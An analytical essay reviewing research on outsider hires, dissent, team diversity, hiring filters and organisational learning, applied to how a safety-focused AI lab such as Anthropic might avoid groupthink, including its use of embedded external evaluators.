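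The newcomers' own ideas did not explain the gain. The Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the 'socially distinct' outsider* (2009) reports that Phillips attributes it to the behavior of the other three members. An existing member who agreed with the outsider risked looking disloyal to his friends, so he tried hard to show that the outsider's view had merit. The rest of the group also worked harder, partly to resolve the discomfort.

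An earlier version of the study, *The Pain is Worth the Gain* (Liljenquist, Williams Phillips and Neale, 2003), supports this account. It compared old members according to whether the newcomer shared their opinion. Those who agreed with a newcomer from their own house felt that this confirmed their view, but they performed worse than those who did not agree with the newcomer. Those who agreed with an outsider felt less confirmation and performed well. Liljenquist and colleagues attribute their performance to the threat to their friendships, which made them concentrate on the task.

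All the groups received a newcomer, so the experiment can't show whether adding an outsider is better than adding no one. Familiar newcomers might have made their groups complacent, which would make outsiders look more helpful than they were. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of different beliefs. Students from two sororities presumably agree about most things, but everyone could see which sorority each student belonged to. If that visible difference is enough, a lab could get the same benefit by hiring a bank's security engineer who has shared its fears about AI for a decade, at least until her colleagues stop seeing her as an outsider.

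### Why groups overlook a newcomer who is right

A newcomer sometimes has the fact that matters. Sydney Phlegar and colleagues tested this situation in an experiment published in *Communications Psychology* in June 2026 and described in detail by the website Silicon Canals. Two people chatted by text for five minutes about what makes a good airline pilot while a third watched a nature video. The three then had ten minutes to choose a pilot together, and one of them held extra facts that made the right choice clear. Across 370 teams, groups chose correctly 28.7% of the time when one of the original pair held these facts, but only 15% of the time when the newcomer did.

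The researchers told participants, at random, that they had scored high or low on a test of insight. Teams did somewhat better when the person with the key facts had a high score (23.5% compared with 16.0%), but that difference could easily be chance. Both rates are low, considering that 75% of people who read all the facts alone saw which candidate was best. An impressive CV may therefore not be enough to get a newcomer heard, although a made-up test score is a poor substitute for a reputation. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and a typed chat removes most of the ways people show they know what they are talking about.

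In *Minority Influence in Work Teams* (2004), Choi and Levine had teams monitor simulated aircraft. Some teams chose their own strategy and others used one that the experimenters assigned. After each team had succeeded or failed, a newcomer joined and proposed a different strategy. Teams were more likely to adopt it if they had failed, and more likely if their original strategy had been assigned. Anthropic resembles the teams that were least likely to adopt the newcomer's strategy, because its founders chose their own strategy and the company's revenue suggests that it is working commercially. An outsider there might get a better hearing after a serious incident, but that would be too late to help prevent it.

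A group's use of a newcomer's knowledge also depends on whether they feel they belong to the same team. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Groups via Personnel Rotation*, Kane, Argote and Levine (2005) had small groups make paper boats and then moved a member from one group to another. The receiving group was more likely to adopt the newcomer's better method if all of them saw themselves as part of one larger team. Rink, Kane and colleagues (2013) reviewed five decades of such research in *Team Receptivity to Newcomers* and found that teams use a newcomer's knowledge relatively seldom.

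*How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare?* describes an experiment with real jobs. Some schools received new staff with the same educational background as the existing team, others received staff with a different background, and a control group received nobody. Teams that received either kind of newcomer reflected more on their work and goals than the control group did. A different background only led colleagues to judge newcomers as less competent and less cooperative, although these newcomers performed just as well. The control group makes this a useful check on the sorority experiment, because it shows that newcomers helped whether or not their background was different.

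An outsider hire's colleagues may examine their own reasoning more carefully because she is different, but they may also discount what she tells them for the same reason. The paper-boat experiment suggests a partial remedy, since people can share an identity without sharing knowledge or opinions. A lab with a strong sense of mission could treat the payments engineer as one of its own from the start. If it waits until she shares the founders' beliefs, it will have less to learn from her.

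### From student groups to an AI lab

A student experiment could make a newcomer look more or less useful than she would be in a meeting at an AI lab, because the conditions differ. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues took away the fact sheets before the discussion, so members had to rely on memory. An engineer at a lab can circulate a document, run a test or raise the matter again next week. She also has a manager and a job title, and after a few months her colleagues will know whether her warnings tend to be right.

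But the students choosing a pilot also knew that one candidate was clearly the best, that each of them had information the others lacked, and that they would all enter a prize draw if they found the answer. A lab deciding whether to release a model can't count on any of this. There may be no agreed right answer, colleagues may want different things, and a mistake about a remote risk may not be discovered for years. The students also had no boss, whereas at Anthropic the founders control the shareholder vote, so a newcomer might persuade everyone at a meeting but not the people who decide.

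One longer study suggests that how a group receives a dissenter still matters after the first hour. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* (Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor, 2017) followed 537 students in 92 groups through a semester. At the end, each group drew a map of how the ideas in the course were connected, and its members rated how much dissent there had been and how far the group had accepted them. Among groups with average or high acceptance, those with more dissent drew more complex maps. Dissent had no detectable effect in the least accepting groups.

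Curşeu and colleagues draw on the theory of "idiosyncrasy credits", which holds that a member earns the right to disagree by first going along with the group. A new hire who followed this approach would keep quiet at the start, when her view of the company was freshest, and might adopt the majority's opinion before she had earned much credit. The study has two weaknesses. The researchers measured dissent without creating it, so the groups' thoughtfulness may have caused the dissent. A complex map can also still be wrong.

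Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang (2009), in *Dissent as a facilitator*, concluded that researchers still had much to learn about how organisations can best use dissent. It seems reasonable to expect effects in the same direction at an AI lab, with early agreement keeping facts hidden, disagreement bringing more of them out, and groups undervaluing what newcomers tell them. But the percentages apply only to the puzzles used in the experiments, so a lab can't assume that an outsider will double its chance of being right because a stranger did so for students solving a murder mystery.

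### Asking an insider to disagree

A lab could produce disagreement without hiring anyone by having a member play devil's advocate, as Janis recommended. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews that found this technique and similar ones improve group decisions. They add that some of the benefit may come from the more orderly discussion these techniques impose.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared people playing devil's advocate with a person who sincerely held the minority view. They tested three versions of the advocate, varying what the others knew about her real opinion. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the advocates, even one who was known to believe what she was saying. It seems to matter that a person disagrees of her own accord and at her own risk. However, the experimenters measured the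 ideas people produced, and a group with more good ideas can still make the wrong choice.

At a lab with a like-minded founding cohort, a devil's advocate will tend to miss whatever her colleagues miss. But a lab can introduce the role immediately at almost no cost, and there is no danger of dilution, because the advocate returns to her own opinion after the meeting. A lab that already has sceptics on its staff would do better to ask what they think.

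### Reviewers who are not on the payroll

A lab can also let outsiders examine its work without employing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators. These are people from another organisation who have much the same access as employees, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. As Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei concedes in the essay that although Anthropic's published reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

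Embedded evaluators' work includes what people often expect outsider hires to do. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that evaluators can follow how the company makes decisions, speak directly to employees and identify blind spots. Someone who talks to many teams could also bring together facts that each team knows alone, as a hidden profile requires. A reviewer who sees only the finished product can't do this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about risks that depend on a company's procedures, controls and norms. Apollo has a stake in the idea because it tests AI models and is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

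An evaluator can disagree sincerely, which a devil's advocate can't always do, and doesn't depend on the people she criticises for promotion. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. That condition is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

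The other main evaluator, METR, is a nonprofit that assesses frontier models and has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In May 2026, before its staff moved in, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on AI that automates AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results gave little information about the overall risk because of the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a way in which AI could speed up research substantially. A new hire with a background in statistics might have noticed the survey's flaws, but she would have had to tell her own colleagues that they had not supported their conclusion.

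Six METR employees began working at Anthropic in October with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed a newer report on the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

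Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions, while EconoTimes stresses that it can demand redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms both points, stating that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers. The redactions make it hard for the public to judge who is right when METR and Anthropic disagree. They matter less for groupthink inside the company, where at least some people can see the evidence.

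In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors.

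METR's two reviews show that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, but they do not resolve the concern about personal ties. Reviewers who aren't paid by a company can still have formed their ideas about AI in the same circles as its founders. They will then find errors of execution, such as a badly designed survey, more easily than errors in the premises they share with the company. Accenture's evaluators may have more intellectual independence because their experience is in how ordinary businesses use AI, but Anthropic pays their employer. A lab that wanted both intellectual and financial independence would need reviewers from another field with another source of funding.

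Evaluators also can't do everything that a hire does. Six people among about 5,300 employees can't attend many meetings, and they don't write the code or repair the access controls. Executives can also ignore the evaluators' reports as easily as a committee can ignore a newcomer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

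Amodei now wants to make embedded evaluators compulsory. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation, and embedded evaluators are third on the list that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A law could prevent a company from removing evaluators once they became inconvenient, which would meet one of Gyges's objections. It would also need independence rules like those for accountants to deal with the personal ties.

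## How much team diversity improves decisions on average

The experiments on newcomers mostly used puzzles that a group could solve by pooling what its members knew. Working teams don't always face such puzzles, and many differences between colleagues have little to do with the task. Researchers who compared thousands of working teams found that more diverse teams perform better on average, but by a margin too small for team members to notice.

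Popular accounts often cite a much larger figure, 87%, from a study by the start-up Cloverpop. According to Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive*, the study found that teams of mixed gender, location and age made better decisions than individuals 87% of the time. The study did not compare mixed teams with uniform teams, which might also have beaten individuals.

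### More information, more friction

In *Work group diversity and group performance* (2004), the psychologists Daan van Knippenberg, Carsten De Dreu and Astrid Homan combined two older ideas into the categorization-elaboration model. The first is that people who differ know different things, so a mixed team has more information and views to draw on. The team benefits if its members exchange, discuss and combine them, which the model calls elaboration. The second is that people sort their colleagues into "us" and "them", and trust "them" less. In the model, any kind of difference can have either effect.

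The two effects don't simply add up, because friction between subgroups also disrupts the exchange and discussion of information. If the researchers on a team see the engineer from the payments company as one of the product people and rarely talk to her, they learn little of what she knows.

A team without friction can also waste what its members know. *Synergy from diversity* (van Knippenberg, Nishii and Dwertmann, 2020) says that a team gains from its differences when the task requires thought and members want to do well, can understand each other's knowledge and have time to combine it. Friction is more likely when a difference coincides with rank or role. For example, if most of a hospital's doctors are men and most of its nurses are women, there may be more tension between male and female doctors. A safety-focused lab could create a similar pattern by reserving research jobs for people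 who worry about AI and hiring others only to run its servers.

### An average close to zero

The largest meta-analysis on this subject, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* by Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), pools 2,638 results from 615 reports. The researchers searched in 13 languages and had their plan reviewed and accepted before they began collecting data systematically, which limited their freedom to choose the analysis with the most interesting result. They left out most studies of students, so their evidence comes largely from real workplaces.

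| Kind of diversity | Average correlation with performance | How often the more diverse of two teams does better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All kinds together | 0.024 | 50.8% |
| Demographic, such as age, gender and ethnicity | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive, such as education, personality and values | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related, meaning function and length of service | 0.042 | 51.3% |

The last column converts the correlation, r, into a probability, assuming that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve. The chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams also performs better is then

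1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.024, this gives 50.8%, so the more diverse team would do better in about 508 of 1,000 pairs of teams, eight more than if diversity made no difference.

Wallrich and colleagues decided in advance to treat any correlation below 0.1 as too weak to matter, and all the averages were clearly below that. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but even a correlation of 0.1 would mean the more diverse of two teams did better only 53% of the time.

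Individual results varied widely around the average. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, so the more diverse team could do better 45% to 57% of the time. They therefore looked for conditions that might explain when diversity helps and when it hurts.

Some conditions made a small difference. Cognitive and job-related diversity had a more positive link with performance when the task was complex, but demographic diversity did not. The average correlation between diversity and performance was 0.058 in research and development teams and 0.020 in other teams, and the figures for creative or innovative work were almost the same. At the research and development figure, the more diverse of two teams would do better 51.8% of the time.

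When people rated a team's performance, job-related diversity looked more useful and demographic diversity less useful than when researchers used objective measures. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that beliefs about diversity may affect how people see a team more than how it performs. The students in the sorority experiment also misjudged their groups.

Other conditions that researchers had expected to matter did not. Diversity was no more useful in teams whose members depended closely on each other, and the time a team had spent together made no consistent difference. The link between diversity and performance has not grown stronger over the years. Wallrich and colleagues could not test whether this link depends on members feeling safe to speak up, because too few studies reported it, but it may well be one of the most important conditions.

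The link between team diversity and performance was more positive in countries where people defer less to those in power. Wallrich and colleagues take this as a sign that teams should share authority. The evidence is tentative, because national culture is only a rough guide to how a particular team makes decisions, but it is consistent with the experiments in which leaders who pushed their own view got fewer ideas from their teams.

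### Why the average might understate the benefit

These figures measure performance, which depends only partly on good decisions. About 43% of the results concern top management teams, and many of those studies judged the team by its company's finances. If diversity had a correlation of 0.2 with the quality of executives' decisions, and that quality had a correlation of 0.2 with profits, diversity's correlation with profits would be only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, assuming it affected profits in no other way. A worthwhile improvement in decisions could therefore barely show in a company's financial results.

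The average is also based on the assumption that each additional bit of diversity has the same effect. The first person who thinks differently may help a lot and the fifth hardly at all, as in the pilot-selection experiment, where one dissenter in a group of three was enough. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports tested for any curve. Most of those that predicted its shape predicted that moderate diversity would work best, but only one properly tested whether performance fell again beyond some point.

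Correlations can also overstate the benefit of diversity. For instance, success may make it easier for a company to recruit from many fields. Wallrich and colleagues also found signs that researchers had published fewer negative results about demographic diversity than expected, which might have slightly raised the average correlation for demographic diversity.

### Do the good and bad effects cancel out?

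If diversity brings both information and friction, a near-zero average could mean that two large effects cancel out. Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor tested this explanation in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, using 218 studies covering 37,192 teams. They examined whether each of six kinds of diversity was associated with more elaboration and more division into subgroups.

Reineke and colleagues detected only one of the twelve possible links. Ethnically diverse teams exchanged slightly less information (−0.07), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Divided teams shared much less information and scored lower on objective measures of performance, but the usual measures of diversity did not predict which teams would be divided. Reineke and colleagues conclude that the weak average does not come from two effects cancelling out.

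That conclusion is stronger than their data allow. They often used a lack of cohesion as a substitute for division because few studies had measured division directly, and each of the twelve links rested on between 7 and 19 studies. A 2024 meta-analysis by Traylor and colleagues, with 406 results from 38,304 teams, did find more division in demographically diverse teams, but it found no support for a link with elaboration. The two analyses disagree about division, but neither found that diverse teams reliably make more use of what their members know.

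Van Knippenberg and colleagues describe the categorization-elaboration model as well supported by research, but a later review, *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025), gives reason for doubt. It examined 172 studies published since the model appeared. More than half used the model's central idea, that friction and information affect each other, in their theoretical arguments, but less than a quarter measured both in a way that could test it. In 87% of the studies, researchers did not apply the idea consistently from the introduction through to the measurements. The model remains a sensible account of what could happen in a diverse team, but researchers have often cited its central idea without testing it.

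Whether a diverse team divides may depend on how its members' differences line up. A faultline is a potential split where several differences coincide, as when all the older members are engineers and all the younger ones work in sales. Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues pooled 168 studies in *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* and found that teams with faultlines had more conflict but did not directly perform worse. The harm depended on whether members came to see themselves as separate camps.

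A fast-growing lab could easily have a faultline of this kind. Its outsider hires may differ from the founding cohort in their beliefs about AI, previous industry, length of service, job and the price at which they received their stock. A manager can weaken the faultline by mixing these differences within teams, such as by putting a long-serving engineer who worries about AI and a new hire who doesn't on the same security project.

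### Differences of belief

Most of this research is about differences other than belief. Even in the category that Wallrich and colleagues call cognitive, 60% of the results concern the level or subject of people's degrees. They had enough studies of diversity in personal values to estimate its link to performance separately, and found no detectable relationship. Diversity of function, such as engineering or finance, had a small positive relationship with performance.

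Triana, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship Between Team Deep‐Level Diversity and Team Performance*, pooled 280 results from 94 papers on deep-level diversity, by which they mean differences in personality, values and culture. As Wallrich and colleagues summarise the findings, deep-level diversity had no detectable correlation with performance (−0.01). But teams with more of it had somewhat more conflict (0.14) and worked together slightly less well (−0.13). The damage to teamwork was greater in executive teams, which should concern a lab that wants disagreement among its leaders.

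More conflict did not noticeably worsen performance, perhaps because the increase in conflict was too small to have much effect. Even if conflict had a correlation of −0.3 with performance, an increase of this size would contribute only 0.14 × −0.3, or about −0.04. The additional viewpoints may also have made up for the conflict, but the averages can't show whether they did.

The effect of team diversity probably depends on how the members differ. *Unpacking our Differences* (2025) hypothesizes that differences in goals and personality harm a new company's early prospects more than differences in age, gender or ethnicity. The review *Cognitive and Neurodiversity in Groups* (2024) distinguishes differences in level of ability from differences in how people think, and argues that differences in thinking mainly bring gains. An engineer new to AI differs from her colleagues in both ways, since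 she knows less about language models and more about keeping a payments network running.

In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They found that articles edited by a balanced mix of left-leaning and right-leaning editors were of higher quality than those by editors who leaned the same way. The pattern was clearest for political articles but also held for science. They inferred each editor's politics from how much that person contributed to conservative and liberal articles, and surveyed some editors to check this method.

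The mixed teams also debated longer, stayed closer to the substance, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. Those policies require reliable sources and a neutral point of view, so editors who disagree about politics can use them to settle what an article should contain. Colleagues deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release have no equally established rules. Editors also choose which articles to work on and can leave an argument, so the teams that stayed together may have been unusually good at handling disagreement.

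*Duality in Diversity* (Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava, 2020) used employees' online reviews of nearly 500 listed firms to study two kinds of cultural diversity that a single measure would combine. One was how much employees disagreed with each other about what their company's culture was like, and the other was how many different ideas each employee used to describe it. Firms with more disagreement between employees tended to be less profitable, while those whose employees each held more varied ideas tended to have more success with patents and higher market valuations.

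This suggests that a lab might gain more from people who can each think in several ways than from two camps that each think in only one way. An engineer who takes catastrophic risk seriously and also judges plans by how they would fail on a busy night could be more useful than a believer and a sceptic who can't understand each other. But people who post reviews of their employers may not be typical, and falling profits could cause employees to disagree. The reviews were also about company culture in general, and profit is a poor measure of how well a lab handles danger.

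### The theorem that diversity beats ability

People who want a stronger case for diversity sometimes cite a mathematical proof from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Hong and Page imagined a problem with a limited number of possible solutions, each with a fixed value. A person starts from one solution and moves to better ones until she gets stuck. In a team, the next person continues from there, and they take turns until nobody can improve the result.

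The theorem rests on these main assumptions:

- Everyone agrees on how good each solution is, and nobody ever moves to a worse one.
- No single person can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the team is short of the best solution, someone in the population can improve on the current one.
- One type of problem solver is better on average than all the others.

In a small example, four solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and each is equally likely to be the starting point.

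| Start | Ann stops at | Ben stops at | Two Anns stop at | Ann and Ben stop at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3.75** | **2.75** | **3.75** | **4** |

Ann is much better than Ben, but a second Ann adds nothing because she gets stuck in the same place as the first. Ben is weak overall, but he happens to be able to continue from there.

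Hong and Page's proof extends this to large groups. A big enough pool will contain so many copies of the best type that a company picking the best performers ends up with a team of Anns. A large enough random team will contain every type, including Ann, and the third assumption then guarantees that it finds the best solution. The theorem compares a team of identical experts with a team that has the same expert plus every other type. It doesn't show that a company can replace ability with diversity.

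The mathematician Abigail Thompson similarly argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial when stated plainly and has no bearing on real groups. Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which ten randomly chosen problem solvers beat the ten best by about two points on a 100-point scale. Thompson attributed this result to the benefits of randomness in a search, not to diversity.

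The assumption that everyone agrees on the value of each solution is a particular problem at an AI lab. A researcher who fears catastrophe may see a three-month delay as an improvement, while a colleague without that fear sees it as a loss, so they could keep reversing each other's changes. The assumption is more realistic for a question such as how an intruder might steal a model, because both want to find the weak point. Adding someone with different experience can help there if she knows something relevant.

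### What a lab could expect from diversity alone

A lab that made its teams more diverse and changed nothing else should expect little or no visible improvement, and it probably couldn't measure one. To detect a correlation of 0.024 by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 13,600 teams. Even the higher correlation for research and development would require about 2,300. If Anthropic divided its 5,300 employees into teams of six, it would have fewer than 900 teams. A story about one mixed team that did very well or very badly is therefore almost no evidence about diversity in general.

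The lab could improve its chances by hiring for differences that bear on the work. The average effects of functional and values diversity are small, but they give more reason to hire an engineer for her knowledge of how systems fail than for her lack of worry about AI. She is also more likely to help with an open problem, such as finding ways around a safeguard, than with a routine one. Van Knippenberg and colleagues recommend that companies hold teams accountable for how they reach decisions by having them describe the process. For a release decision, a team could record each objection, who raised it, and the evidence offered in response.

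We can't learn much about rare disasters from these studies. Profits and supervisors' ratings mostly reflect ordinary work, and a team can score well on both for years while sharing a false assumption that has not yet mattered. Few of the teams probably resembled a founding cohort in which nearly everyone held the same unusual belief. An outsider who exposed a false assumption could be worth hiring even if she didn't change her team's average performance, but nobody has measured how often outsiders do this.

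## Whether the difference survives hiring and induction

An outsider hire can challenge a shared assumption only if she still doubts it when she arrives and speaks up before her new colleagues persuade her of it. Researchers have studied both hiring and induction in ordinary companies, but the evidence from safety-focused labs consists of a few personal accounts and some press reports.

### How a company's staff become alike

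In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that the people in an organisation largely determine how it behaves, and that they become more alike over time. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises the cycle he described. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), organisations choose applicants who resemble the existing staff (selection), and people who don't fit in leave (attrition). Staff can become more alike in this way without anyone intending it. Schneider predicted that an organisation would eventually stagnate and decline if the cycle went unchecked.

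Early tests of this attraction-selection-attrition model gave it little support. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people who had job offers from the same two organisations but chose differently. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but not in any other need measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no link between similarity of personality and who left.

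Later studies were more favourable, but most compared organisations with each other at a single point in time. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a comparison can't show whether any of them became more uniform. The study collected data at several points in time and found that organisations did become more uniform, to varying degrees. Selection contributed most, which suggests that whom a lab hires matters more than who later leaves.

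All these studies measured personality or personal needs, and people with similar personalities could still disagree about AI. The effect on beliefs might be stronger, because interviewers can ask candidates what they believe.

*Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012) draws on 120 interviews with employers at elite law firms, investment banks and consulting firms, and on observation of a hiring committee. Evaluators wanted competent people who also resembled them in hobbies, experiences and manner, and they often gave this resemblance more weight than a candidate's likely productivity.

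The interviewers at these firms were mostly working professionals who had little training in interviewing and might later share an office with the people they chose. Most applicants came from the same few universities and looked similar on paper, which left more room for personal impressions. Rivera acknowledges that elite firms are not typical employers, but they resemble AI labs, which also pay very well and have many strong applicants.

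### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic deliberately tests for shared values, whereas Rivera's evaluators favoured people like themselves without any policy telling them to. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. An interviewer asked one applicant how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Other applicants remember a more general question about safety decisions that reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

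Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews "since day one". But two former employees told Axios that the stock question was added later, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that candidates were being asked it by 2025. The company has since gone public in what *Machine Gods* (Roose and Newton, 2026) describes as a record-breaking IPO, so candidates who are asked whether they would accept losing their shares can now look up the market price.

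The question concerns only half of an AI risk commitment, the willingness to give up money. A candidate could pass without believing that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, although someone who considers AI harmless would presumably find the sacrifice hard to welcome. Candidates also give up nothing by saying yes in an interview. One Blind user reported telling the interviewer honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer did not seem to like this.

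A more calculating candidate would have given a different answer. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies. Most of this preparation is probably for technical interviews, but anyone can now read about the stock question and rehearse an answer.

A recruiter asked Vendrov to make an equity pledge, which was a harder test because it involved a promise. He agreed, but he couldn't tell whether the job offer depended on his agreeing. Even a costly promise is weaker evidence of a person's convictions if they think they need to make it to get the job.

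### What a hiring filter lets through

The pass rates for Anthropic's culture interview are not public, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of applicants have an AI risk commitment, and the interview passes 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. Then suppose coaching raises the pass rate of uncommitted applicants to 50%.

| | Applicants | Pass without coaching | Pass with coaching |
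| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committed | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Not committed | 700 | 140 | 350 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **380** | **590** |
| **Committed share** | **30%** | **63%** | **41%** |

If the rest of the hiring process treats both groups alike, 63% of hires are committed without coaching and 41% with it. The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the number of committed people for each uncommitted one:

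odds among hires = odds among applicants × (pass rate of committed ÷ pass rate of uncommitted)

Without coaching, the odds that a hire is committed are 3/7 × 80/20 = 12/7, or 63% again. For 90% of hires to be committed, the odds would have to be 9 to 1, so the interview would need to pass committed applicants 21 times as often as others, which would be remarkable for an interview.

The committed share of hires also depends on who applies. If Anthropic's fame and salaries attracted so many new applicants that only 10% were committed, the committed share of hires would fall from 63% to 31%, even though the interview worked as well as before.

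If a lab's interviews screen effectively for belief in its mission, most of the outsiders it hires will come from other fields but already share its views. The engineer from the payments company gets the job because she was already worried about AI, and she brings her knowledge of incident reviews. That is good news for anyone who fears that outsiders will dilute the lab's focus on safety. But it should disappoint people who hope that newcomers will question the founders' premises, since the lab has rejected most of the applicants who would do so.

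An interview that fails to exclude outsiders by belief doesn't necessarily help either, because many of them get in by concealing what they think. Someone who told an interviewer that she would happily see her shares become worthless is poorly placed to argue a month later that the company worries too much. The best dissenter might be the candidate who admits to caring about the money, and an interviewer who wants a different answer will tend to reject that person. The moral quandary question could partly make up for this if interviewers favour people who once objected to an employer's plans.

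### March's model of learning at work

Hiring settles what newcomers believe on their first day. To study what happens afterwards, March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, wrote a computer simulation of an organisation whose members learn from its accepted beliefs and also change them. It has these parts:

- **Reality** consists of 30 facts. Each has a value of 1 or −1, with equal probability.
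- **Individual beliefs** belong to 50 people. On each fact, a person starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion.
- **The organisational code** is the accepted view on each fact, as found in the organisation's rules, norms and procedures. It starts at 0 on everything.
- **Socialisation** happens in every period. Where the code contains a view and a person's belief differs from it, the person adopts the code's view with probability p₁.
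- **Learning by the code** also happens in every period, but only from people who are right about more facts than the code is. If those among them who disagree with the code on a fact outnumber those who agree by k, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ.

With p₂ = 0.5, the code changes half the time when these better-informed people favor a change by a majority of one, and 87.5% of the time when the majority is three. Nobody in the simulation can check a belief against reality. People learn only from the code, which changes only in response to them. Eventually they all share the same beliefs, some of them false, and learning stops.

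March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. The final beliefs were more accurate when people adopted the code slowly, because those who kept their own views for longer gave the organisation more to learn from. They were most accurate when people adopted the code slowly and the code itself changed readily.

A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mixture's average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners gained most of the knowledge, so an individual has no obvious reason to learn slowly even if the organisation needs some people who do.

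March then added turnover, replacing some people in each period with newcomers whose beliefs were random. Turnover made the code less accurate when socialisation was slow, because people left before anyone had learned much, but a moderate amount made it more accurate when socialisation was fast.

Turnover mattered most when the facts changed over time. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every period. With no turnover, the code first improved and then decayed until it was no better than guesswork, because everyone had come to agree and nobody noticed that the facts had changed. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. This matters for an AI lab because beliefs about what models can do may be out of date within months.

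Rapid growth has part of the same effect because it brings in people who have not yet absorbed the code. If the median Anthropic employee really has been there for only about nine months, the company has many such people.

### Why newcomers help although they know less

In March's model, newcomers know less than the people they replace. Suppose the code is right about 24 of the 30 facts. A long-serving employee who has fully absorbed it is also right about 24, but has nothing to add. On average, a newcomer with random beliefs is right about only ten, but two of those are among the six that the code gets wrong.

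The code won't change in response to her yet, because she is right less often than it is. She first has to learn most of what her colleagues know while keeping at least one of her two useful beliefs. If socialisation is fast (p₁ = 0.9), a typical newcomer has only about a 4% chance of being right more often than the code after one period. Even if she is, she has a 90% chance in the next period of giving up each useful belief she still has, unless the code changes first. If socialisation is slow (p₁ = 0.1), she takes longer to catch up, but she has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of still holding a particular useful belief after ten periods.

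An outsider hire is most useful after she has learned enough for her colleagues to take her seriously and before she agrees with them about everything. The theory of idiosyncrasy credits describes a similar difficulty, in which people earn a group's tolerance for dissent partly by conforming first.

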